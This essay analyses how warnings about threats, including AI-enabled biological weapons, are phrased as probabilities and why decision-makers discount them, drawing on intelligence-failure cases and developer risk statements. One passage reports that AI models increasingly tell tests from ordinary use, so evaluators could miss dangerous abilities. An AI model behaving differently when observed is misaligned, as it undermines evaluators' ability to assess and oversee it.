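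The third part matters most to an official choosing between acting now and waiting. The cost-loss rule uses only the probability, so for an immediate decision a shaky 30% and a solid 30% justify the same action. But if a laboratory trial due next month could move the shaky estimate to 5% or 70%, it may be worth waiting for the result.

### How readers interpret the words

A scale works only if readers know it. David Budescu and colleagues tested this on the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Their paper, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Some participants read the panel's sentences with only the verbal terms and had its definitions in a separate table. Others read the same sentences with the numerical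 range beside each term.

People who saw only the words in the text took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. Those who saw the numbers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms.

*Verbal Probabilities* (2019), by Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale. The researchers randomly assigned 924 people to four groups. One group read statements with the range in brackets, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could click to open the full table, a third could see the range by hovering over the term, and the fourth got no numbers. On average, 66% of interpretations in the group with brackets matched the official scale, compared with 32% in the group without numbers. Only the brackets made a substantial difference,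 so printing the scale on the inside cover of a report probably does little to help readers.

Even with the range in front of them, participants gave an answer outside it about a third of the time. Some may have been reporting their own opinion of the event rather than what the author meant. They were also members of the public, and an official who reads intelligence every morning may learn the scale. But Kent's colleagues were professionals who had written the sentence themselves, and they still disagreed about what it meant.

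### What rounding costs

Replacing numbers with words also discards some of the analyst's information. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts of political events from the tournament behind Tetlock's superforecasting programme. They rounded each numerical forecast to match the verbal categories that analysts use, then compared its accuracy with the original's. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including rounding to the seven categories of Directive 203. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, because their fine distinctions had been informative.

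A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. Researchers often score a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If an event has a true probability p and the analyst reports r, the average score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the error added by reporting the wrong number. Suppose an analyst correctly thinks the probability is 22% but writes "unlikely", and her reader takes this to mean 32.5%, the middle of the American range for that word. The unavoidable part is 0.172, and writing "unlikely" instead of 22% adds 0.011, so the error grows by about 6%.

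That is a small loss on average, but it can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, vaccinating a city was worthwhile above 30%. The analyst's estimate was below that threshold, but the reader understood it to be above.

The Brier score is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. If the true probability is 0.1% and a reader takes it to be 3%, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 30, yet the score worsens by less than 0.001 on average. So although Friedman's evidence supports using numbers for ordinary political forecasts, it cannot show whether anyone can reliably tell a 0.1% danger from a 3% one.

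### A record of real forecasts

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their judgements, which gave Mandel and Barnes an unusual chance to compare those numbers with what later happened.

The Canadian analysts' forecasts were very good at separating events that happened from events that did not, and accounted for about three quarters of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts made this distinction better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. For example, an underconfident analyst might give 75% to a set of events of which 90% happen, and 25% to a set of which 10% happen. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident about harder questions and about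 those that mattered more for policy.

Fear of being blamed for a confident mistake on an important subject could explain this pattern, although the analysts rarely chose probabilities in the middle of the scale, between 40% and 60%. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove much of the underconfidence afterwards by adjusting the numbers. An agency can make this correction only if it has kept numerical records.

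These results may not generalise far, because the forecasts came from one small organisation, where Barnes had been a manager, and the analysts chose which predictions to put in their reports. Some outcomes may also have been easy to foresee, such as whether a government would survive the next six months, since most do.

The result also does not mean that analysts are underconfident about AI and biological weapons. The Canadians made many forecasts and soon found out whether they were right, so they could learn from their mistakes. The Cambridge laboratory trial provided one of the few tests of anyone's judgement about whether AI could help a novice make a pathogen, and the forecasters greatly overestimated how many participants would finish.

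### The objection to numbers

Many analysts dislike using numbers because they suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Readers who see "35%" may assume it was calculated, when it was a judgement made by three people in a meeting. In 2011, officials gave President Barack Obama estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan. Obama treated the odds as roughly even, and later said that such probabilities disguised uncertainty rather than giving him more useful information.

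The spread of those estimates was useful because it showed that people with access to the same evidence disagreed. If they had all written that bin Laden "may well" be there, nobody would have noticed the disagreement. An analyst who worries about false precision can give a range such as "between 20% and 45%", which implies less precision than "35%" but is clearer than "unlikely".

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser used survey experiments to test the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. National security professionals judged proposals for risky action, with the chances expressed in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more interested in gathering further information.

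Their other finding partly supports the critics. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Numbers may therefore be safer for the officials who read warnings than for the untrained analysts who write them. Training and feedback might help these analysts, but those who specialise in an unprecedented threat get little feedback.

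Besides conveying a probability, a phrase can emphasise either the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 1999 that people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although people assigned the two phrases similar probabilities. Similarly, "We cannot rule out an attack" and "there is no firm evidence of an attack" could describe the same facts but leave readers with different impressions.

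### "Cannot rule out"

The best-known warnings about AI and biological weapons use that first form. In 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 protections. The company said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called the decision precautionary.

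Taken literally, the phrase excludes only probabilities of practically zero. Someone who puts the probability at 1% cannot rule the danger out, and neither can someone who puts it at 60%.

It is more informative in context, because Anthropic did not apply it to every model. At the same launch, the company felt able to rule out the need for the stronger safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model. Readers could infer that Anthropic's evidence about the two models differed, but not how close either model was to being dangerous.

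Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes figures from the planning trial that help fill this gap. The company had set a capability threshold at which it would apply stronger safeguards. In this trial, the threshold was a score 2.8 times that of people who had only the internet.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.0 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.7 |
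| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.5 |
| Threshold | 70% | 2.8 |

The Opus 4 result was below the threshold, but its margin of error included the threshold. The Sonnet 4 result was below the threshold even at the top of its margin. Here "cannot rule out" is exact enough to turn into a rough probability. If the 13-point margin is one standard error, there is about a 30% chance that the true Opus 4 score reaches 70%. If it marks a 95% interval, the chance is about 15%. Both figures treat the internet-only score as exact and ignore anything the company believed before the trial.

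The range of 15% to 30% is only the probability that the model passes a mark in a written exercise, in which every participant who used the model still made critical errors. Anthropic also drew on other evidence, including conversations in which biosecurity specialists tested the model. Anthropic did not publish its overall probability that the model would give serious help, and that probability could have been higher or lower than 15% to 30%.

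That may not have mattered for the company's own purpose. If stronger safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 5%, a developer that is sure the probability is above 5% does not need to know whether it is 6% or 60%. But other people read the statement too. A health ministry considering a vaccine stockpile has different costs, and it cannot tell from the phrase whether the probability is above or below its own threshold.

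Anthropic's wording has also shifted. In 2025 it could not rule out that the model had an ability. In the 2026 document it describes itself as "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". Whether a safeguard is needed depends on its cost and the harm it might prevent, as well as on what the model can do, so someone could accept the second statement and reject the first.

By February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". This is compatible with the earlier, more worried-sounding warning because the newer judgement takes account of safeguards and of how likely anyone is to misuse the models. For new kinds of weapon, the company's judgement was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". This expresses both probability and confidence, although Directive 203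 would require a separate sentence for each.

Neither "low" nor "very low" comes with a number, so a reader could take "very low" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The company is more specific about why it is uncertain. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and it has to test models on safe substitutes for the real tasks. It has also acknowledged that its staff disagree about the size of the risk, and even about whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it. That disagreement is a fair reason to give a wide range, but outsiders could learn more from it if the company published the staff's estimates.

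### Warnings at second hand

The *International AI Safety Report* repeats this wording to explain why several companies added safeguards in 2025. In that sentence, Bengio and colleagues say what the companies did and why, but they do not give a probability that the models would "meaningfully help novices" or define "meaningfully".

Such caution is reasonable in a document with so many contributors, whose advisers were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. A group that size could probably agree more easily on what companies had announced than on a number. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. This is a reason for low analytic confidence in the results of all such tests.

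Qualifications tend to disappear as a warning spreads. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "could no longer rule out their models helping people with scant scientific background" to develop such weapons. Anthropic had written "confidently rule out" and added the condition that people "were to try", but the article omits both qualifications. Without the condition, a statement about what a model could do for a determined person begins to sound like a forecast of what people will do with it. The article also balances the warning with the Cambridge trial, which found no significant benefit from AI.

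The second and third versions mostly report what the companies had announced, so they add little evidence to the first and are not separate warnings.

### The MI5 speech

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. He said AI's potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons" was "not yet realised – but the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

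His phrase "not yet realised" gives little indication of how near the danger is. It could mean that nobody has carried out such an attack, that MI5 knows of no plot, or that no available model is good enough. He was more definite about other misuses, saying that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

"Greatest weight" ranks the danger but does not give its probability. Suppose one misuse has a 50% chance of causing 10 units of harm and another has a 1% chance of causing 1,000. The average harm is 5 units for the first and 10 for the second, so a sensible official would give more weight to the second, even though it is less likely. McCallum's statement is therefore compatible with thinking an AI-enabled biological attack either very improbable or quite likely.

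Answering questions afterwards, he described two separate risks. People with little skill might gain dangerous knowledge if the safeguards on AI models fail, and AI might generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. The first judgement is conditional, so estimating the overall risk also requires knowing how likely the safeguards are to fail, and he gave no figure for that.

The head of MI5 did offer a reason to trust his judgement. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him as saying that after 30 years of assessing threats, "I'm not easy to alarm". This deserves some weight on the plans of terrorists, which MI5 has studied for decades, but it is less relevant to what an AI model can do in a laboratory.

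Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, told the Guardian that states and well-resourced groups were a more immediate concern than novices, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). She and McCallum may not disagree, because he did not say that novices were the most likely danger and she did not say how unlikely they were to succeed. If each had given a probability for each kind of attacker, readers could compare their views.

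McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, which draws on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Anews' *AI could change the stakes on bioweapons* (2026), the centre began work this year and uses all available sources to "separate the bluster from the realities". It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and for threats from foreign states.

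The new centre could fill an important gap, because few other organisations can combine intelligence about attackers' intentions with tests of what AI models can do.

McCallum said the centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", Constantin reports, instead of competing views from different departments. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* adds that ministers would still decide how to respond. A joint assessment saves ministers from having to choose between departments' views, but Kent's colleagues also had a single version, and it hid estimates ranging from 20% to 80%. The centre could avoid this by privately asking each contributing body for its own probability before they discuss the text, then reporting the spread along with the agreed judgement.

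### One warning rewritten

The claim that developers "cannot rule out" serious help to novices could become a statement that people can check and use. The numbers in this version are illustrative, and "serious help" has a definition:

> It is unlikely (20–45%) that the best AI models available in October 2026, with their safeguards removed, would at least double a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work needed to produce a known virus, compared with using the internet alone. Our confidence in this judgement is low because most of the evidence comes from written tests, and experts disagree about how much practical skill a novice can learn from a model. The main evidence against substantial help is a trial of models from mid-2025, in which 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. Newer models may do better. We would raise the estimate above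 50% if a trial large enough to detect a doubling reliably found one with current models, and lower it below 10% if such a trial found little or no difference. We will review the judgement in April 2027, or sooner if a much more capable model is released.

The first paragraph keeps the number next to the word, a format Wintle's experiment supports, and gives the confidence level in a separate sentence. A critic who thinks 20% is too high can point to the evidence she reads differently, which she couldn't do with "cannot rule out". A later trial could also show whether the judgement favoured the wrong answer, which the vaguer phrase didn't allow.

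The estimate is still conditional on somebody trying. Suppose two groups a year attempt to make such a virus, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of at least one success in a year is then about 2%. If there is a 30% probability that AI doubles each group's chance, the figure rises to about 2.6%. If no group is trying, the chance is zero however capable the model is. Developers can estimate the effect of the model, but they need an organisation such as MI5 to estimate how many groups are trying.

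If a developer thinks 20–45% is still a guess and its experts cannot agree on a range that narrow, it could publish a wider one. A range of 1% to 60% would be embarrassing, but a minister would learn from it that the tests had settled very little, and that it might be worth paying for a better trial before buying anything more expensive.

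## Why decision-makers discount warnings

An official can understand a warning and still do nothing about it. The American political scientist Richard Betts thought most serious intelligence failures happen this way. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and he blamed their psychology more than analysts missing the evidence. He took the same view in a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, according to the CIA's review of it.

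Leaders have some understandable reasons for dismissing warnings. One is lack of time. Betts recalls that he could not read all the intelligence relevant to his work, even as a low-level member of the National Security Council's staff. Another is that most predicted disasters never happen. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and reputedly said that he had denied every prediction of war and been wrong only twice. At one prediction a year, he would have been right about 96% of the time while missing both world wars.

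Betts also doubted that any reform could eliminate such failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and each remedy creates new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, for example, leaders will hear more false alarms. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973, Avi Shlaim proposed reforms for Israel in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976). Betts noted that the United States already had an equivalent of each reform, and the attack had surprised American agencies too.

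His account fits the attacks of 11 September 2001 better than the biological cases. Western agencies underestimated Biopreparat because they lacked inside sources, and in Iraq the estimate that leaders received was wrong. A theorist who starts with famous surprise attacks will also tend to blame leaders, because investigators can nearly always find somebody who gave the right warning.

### Precise warnings and receptive leaders

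In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, studied intelligence successes as well as failures, comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway and examining foiled terrorist plots. Broad strategic warnings had preceded many of the failures, so a lack of them could not explain why those attacks succeeded. Defenders prevented attacks when they had precise tactical warning and a leader willing to listen.

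Dahl was explaining how governments stop particular attacks. His finding seems discouraging for anyone warning about AI-enabled biological weapons, since nobody can yet name an attacker or a date, but strategic warning has other uses, such as persuading a government to pay for disease surveillance. Davis cites an argument that a prepared government with no notice of an attack can limit the damage better than an unprepared one that has notice. Strategic warning may also make a leader more receptive to a precise warning later.

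### Warning as persuasion

In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade leaders, whose success depends on who gives the warning, what it says and who hears it. A message that persuades one government may therefore fail with another.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes the months before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The European Union's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements, and the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their colleagues. Other governments already thought of the two ministers as hawks on Russia and discounted their warnings. Several of those governments also had close energy ties with Russia.

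Prejudice against hawks cannot fully explain why a government would discount the two ministers, because most experts did not expect Russia to intervene either. In a poll of 905 international relations scholars on the eve of the intervention, only 14% thought that it would.

Persuasion is also hard to observe. After an event, anyone can say that a rejected warning came from the wrong person or used the wrong words. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to predict which warnings will persuade decision-makers before knowing the result.

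### Grading a warning

Ikani objects to calling a whole warning process a success or a failure, because reformers may then try to fix a part that worked. She grades three parts separately: the analysis of the threat, the delivery of the warning to decision-makers, and the political response. Each receives one of five grades, from full success to complete failure.

Her example of good analysis wasted by poor communication is Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) before the 2016 American election. American intelligence knew of the intrusion in 2015. An FBI agent called the DNC's switchboard, which put him through to a general help desk. The employee who later spoke to him wrote an unalarming memo, mainly because he doubted the caller was really from the FBI. The DNC did not cooperate fully until nine months after the first call.

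Analysis can also fail even when the government has recognised the general danger. Before COVID-19, British planners rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five, but that of newly identified infectious diseases at only three. They had prepared mainly for influenza, which spreads differently from COVID-19 and for which treatments already existed. Ikani grades the analysis as a significant failure.

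In Ikani's scheme, rejecting a warning is not a political failure if leaders considered it on its merits. This resembles Proctor's standard for success and has the same weakness, since leaders can consider a warning on its merits and still be wrong to reject it. Ikani also assigned the grades herself, knowing what had happened, so it is unclear whether other researchers would agree with her grades.

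### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) recounts that an American review that December called the intelligence before the attack "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". Israeli military intelligence had nevertheless judged war very unlikely because it believed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

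In the usual account, an earlier false alarm contributed to the surprise. Reports in the spring suggested that Egypt would attack in May. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took them seriously and began costly preparations, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that war was coming. According to Betts, Elazar lost credibility when no attack came and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, even when he was right in October.

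The evidence for this is thin. Betts gives it in a footnote and attributes it to a private communication from Michael Handel. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which uses minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings, disputes the whole story of the May alert. It argues that the leaders did not think war was imminent and that the army called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. But the government told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, which was nearly the right date.

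Elazar still pressed for action despite the earlier false alarm. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert despite Zeira's estimate, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. The next morning he proposed a pre-emptive air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan rejected it because of the diplomatic risk. Elazar and Dayan had also overestimated how well the regular army could hold out before the reserves arrived.

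Meir and Dayan's refusal fits Betts's emphasis on leaders, but much of the failure occurred inside military intelligence. By 5 October, five of its six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The leaders did not know this, because they received a single estimate that hid the disagreement. King Hussein of Jordan met Meir secretly shortly before the war, but his warning may have been unclear. Brookings' *Enigma* reports that people still dispute exactly what he told her.

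Egypt's repeated threats did more than any false alarm by Israeli analysts to make the warning signs easy to discount. CIA historian Matthew Penney thinks it was reasonable to read the latest threats as bargaining, because President Sadat had threatened war many times in the previous two years without starting one. An enemy's repeated threats can lead a defender to discount later warnings even if the defender's own analysts never give a false alarm.

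### Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States warned its allies that it expected an attack. President Joe Biden's administration accepted the warning, but the French and German governments were unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

Ikani traces much of this disbelief to the false American claims about Iraqi weapons and to American surprise at the fall of Kabul a few months earlier. A French insider said his colleagues thought American intelligence was "prone to political manipulation". If this is right, a false alarm was still reducing trust in American intelligence almost 20 years later.

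The French had another reason to doubt the American warning. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of their armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the losses from conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Analysts had made a similar mistake about Sadat. French officials might therefore have rejected the warning even if the Americans had been right about Iraq.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the danger in January 2022 and complained that talk of war was damaging the economy. Even a correct warning could hurt his country, and the Americans giving it did not share that harm.

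Dahl's theory explains less here, because Washington had precise warning and receptive leaders but could not stop the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Ikani still counts the American effort as a success because officials understood the threat in time to consider their options. American officials predicted the attack correctly but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, a difference that a single grade for their analysis would hide.

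### Israel in October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. That November, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* that Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack more than a year beforehand. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

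Israeli officials generally believed that Hamas did not want a major war and could not carry out an attack on that scale. The analyst's warning described the method precisely but did not include a date. It also seems to have reached only officials well below the prime minister, and Bergman and Goldman could not establish whether the prime minister had seen the plan. Dahl's condition of a receptive leader was not met, although here the person who needed to be receptive was a mid-level officer.

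On the night before the attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Israeli inquiries later reported that Hamas members had done this before without attacking. Those earlier occasions made the sign less alarming, as Sadat's earlier unfulfilled threats had made the signs of war less alarming in 1973.

The case supports Betts's pessimism about reform. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assessments, but the country suffered another disastrous surprise 50 years later. However, these two surprises cannot show whether the unit prevented others, and nobody outside Israeli intelligence knows how many alarming plans and exercises its officers had correctly dismissed.

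The table applies Ikani's grades to these cases. She herself judged the American warning of 2022 a success, but the other grades are open to argument.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Significant failure, because the official estimate was wrong | Significant failure, because leaders did not hear the analysts' dissent | Moderate, because Elazar raised the alert but the reserves came late |
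| United States, 2022 | Full success on the invasion, though not on the course of the war | Full success | Full success |
| France and Germany, 2022 | Significant failure, although they had the American assessment | Near success | Significant failure |
| Israel, 2023 | Moderate, because one analyst recognised the plan but the prevailing view was wrong | Significant failure, because the warning did not reach the top | Unclear, because leaders may not have seen the warning |

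The warning process failed at a different point in each case. Better access to the president would not have helped the French analysts, and more persuasive writing might not have gotten the Israeli analyst's warning past the colonel.

### Letting officials choose the subjects

Davis wanted officials to take part in warning from the start, by helping to choose the subjects and monitor the trends. He discusses the view that the intelligence before 11 September 2001 was an "inconvenient warning", which senior officials believed without committing themselves as they might have if they had reached the conclusion on their own. An official who has chosen a subject and followed the evidence for months should find it harder to ignore the result.

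Officials also know what they could do about a threat, and analysts often do not. A health minister with a budget decision to make in the spring might ask whether current vaccine stocks would be adequate. An analyst working without input from officials might instead write a general paper on AI and biology that does not inform any decision.

Officials risk choosing subjects they already worry about. Davis cites a 1998 commission on ballistic missiles, led by future Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld, as evidence that policymakers would welcome more work on unlikely threats. But Ikani writes that in 2001 the government had centred its security policy on missile defence and was not receptive to warnings about terrorism. If officials had chosen the subjects that year, they might well have asked for more work on missiles.

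An agency could let officials choose most of the subjects it covers and let analysts choose the rest. Officials would still need to read the warnings on the analysts' subjects, so the agency might ask each official to answer one of them in writing every few months. Investigators could also use these answers later to determine whether an official had rejected a warning on its merits or never read it.

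### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Many officials believe that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. Most of the careful evidence on this comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can count the warnings and see what followed.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms lead people to discount warnings in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved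 both their compliance and their decisions.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries, after controlling for other influences. They did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, and areas with more false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed, such as how quickly people can reach a shelter.

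Surveys conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such link in 2019, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents knew little about the true ratio in their county and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered coastal evacuations for two hurricanes that struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents and found that the first false alarm had little influence on their decisions about the second storm.

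These studies suggest that false alarms can reduce trust, but that a few more seldom destroy it. The casualty figures deserve more weight than a survey that finds no effect, because surveys depend on what people remember or expect to do. Even those figures imply that many people kept responding to tornado warnings in a country where about three quarters of them are false.

### How far weather resembles a rare threat

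A minister may hear only one or two serious warnings about biological weapons in her career, so each could greatly change her opinion of the source. People in tornado country, by contrast, hear so many warnings that one more has little effect on their opinion of the forecasters.

An invented example shows how much one false alarm should weaken an official's trust in later warnings. Suppose the official thinks a new warning unit is equally likely to be good or poor. A good unit warns in 80% of years with a real threat and 10% of quiet years, while a poor one warns in 40% of years whether or not there is a threat. If the unit gives a false alarm in its first year, the official should lower the probability that it is good from 50% to 20%. The likelihood ratio of its next warning, which is how many times as likely a warning is in a year with a real threat as in a quiet year, then falls from 2.4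 to about 1.4.

Some loss of trust is therefore reasonable. But the official should give the unit credit for staying silent when nothing is wrong. Three quiet years without a warning would raise the probability that the unit is good from 20% to 46%. People easily overlook this evidence because nobody holds an inquiry when a unit correctly issues no warning.

A deliberate attack also differs from weather because the attacker can react to a warning. An attacker who sees new defences may give up, which makes a successful warning look like a false alarm. After the 1973 war, many Israelis believed that their preparations in May had deterred Egypt, though minutes from the time give little support for this.

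A warning that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon has no deadline, so it may never become clearly false. Residents given a tornado warning, by contrast, usually learn within an hour whether the tornado has come. Officials can still tire of hearing a warning that hasn't been proved false. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People still disagree about whether that was a false alarm or a sensible precaution, but sceptics have cited it against later warnings.

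Weather studies probably understate how much a false alarm about a biological weapon would harm trust, because the response is more expensive. A family can shelter from a tornado for half an hour, whereas a country that builds a vaccine stockpile pays for it for years.

### What warners stand to gain

According to a study quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *New Global Disclosure Release Analyzes Intelligence Failures*, intelligence agencies regard a failure to warn as a serious error, while the officials who read their reports regard false alarms that way. As a result, officials receive many warnings and treat them as hedging.

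The cost-loss rule shows why both sides may be behaving sensibly. An analyst who fears a miss 99 times as much as a false alarm will warn whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 1%. A minister considering the vaccination programme in the earlier example needs a probability above 30% to go ahead. If the probability is 5%, the analyst is right by her own standard to warn, and the minister is right not to vaccinate. They would misunderstand each other less if the analyst reported that probability.

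AI developers have more complicated incentives. A company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Its warnings might also lead to strict rules that burden smaller competitors or companies that let anyone download their models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

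Developers also have reasons to understate danger, since safeguards are expensive and a worrying test result can delay a product. An outsider who knows only that a company has interests cannot tell whether they led it to overstate or understate the danger. If the company would have given the same warning whether or not the threat was real, the warning is not evidence for or against the threat. An official who distrusts the company should therefore look for other evidence instead of concluding that the threat is false.

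A company's warning deserves more weight when it comes with some sacrifice. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a September 2026 *New York Times* report by Dustin Volz, describes how Anthropic tightened its restrictions on dual-use biology questions, which must frustrate some legitimate customers. This doesn't prove that the company is sincere, because a reputation for safety also has commercial value. Publishing unwelcome results is another good sign. The Cambridge laboratory trial, which Anthropic co-sponsored, found no clear benefit from AI, and a company interested only in frightening people would have preferred a different result.

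Volz also describes how the misuse cases sounded stronger when others retold them. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber has relevant experience, but he asserted an intent that Anthropic said it could not establish. The company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so readers could not judge whether he was right.

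A government could reduce its dependence on such accounts by having its own specialists examine the full records in confidence, including the ordinary cases.

### Test tubes at the White House

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container to a building beside the White House to brief officials. According to RAND, the container held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled. Casagrande said an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. His company had been testing Anthropic's models for biological risks.

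The demonstration was excellent persuasion. The speaker had the right experience, and the message needed no technical knowledge. The officials could also see the object, which gave them a physical reminder of a danger that is otherwise hard to picture, like the vial Colin Powell held up at the United Nations 20 years earlier.

It was much weaker as evidence. RAND's commentary presents it as a sign of how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to making such weapons. But Casagrande was an expert, so his collecting the ingredients did not show that a novice could, and he might have done it without the chatbot. The words "if properly assembled" leave out the laboratory work, which nearly everyone in the Cambridge trial two years later failed at, with or without AI.

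Suppose an expert could have filled such a box 95% of the time if AI gave novices serious help, and 85% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the demonstration should raise a 20% probability that AI gives novices serious help to only about 22%. The demonstration was better evidence that existing controls would not stop a knowledgeable person from gathering the materials.

Officials pay attention to vivid warnings, and someone whose warning isn't vivid may not get a meeting. After seeing Casagrande's box, officials could reasonably have asked for a controlled trial with novices. He could have made the demonstration more informative by bringing two boxes of harmless substitutes, one collected by a novice with a chatbot and the other by a novice with a search engine.

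## Agreeing responses before the evidence is clear

Roberta Wohlstetter did not expect better intelligence to remove the uncertainty she found in the records of Pearl Harbor, so she advised governments to prepare actions that would be right and feasible even when the signals were ambiguous. An official who follows this advice decides what is worth doing about a possible threat without first having to decide whether it is real.

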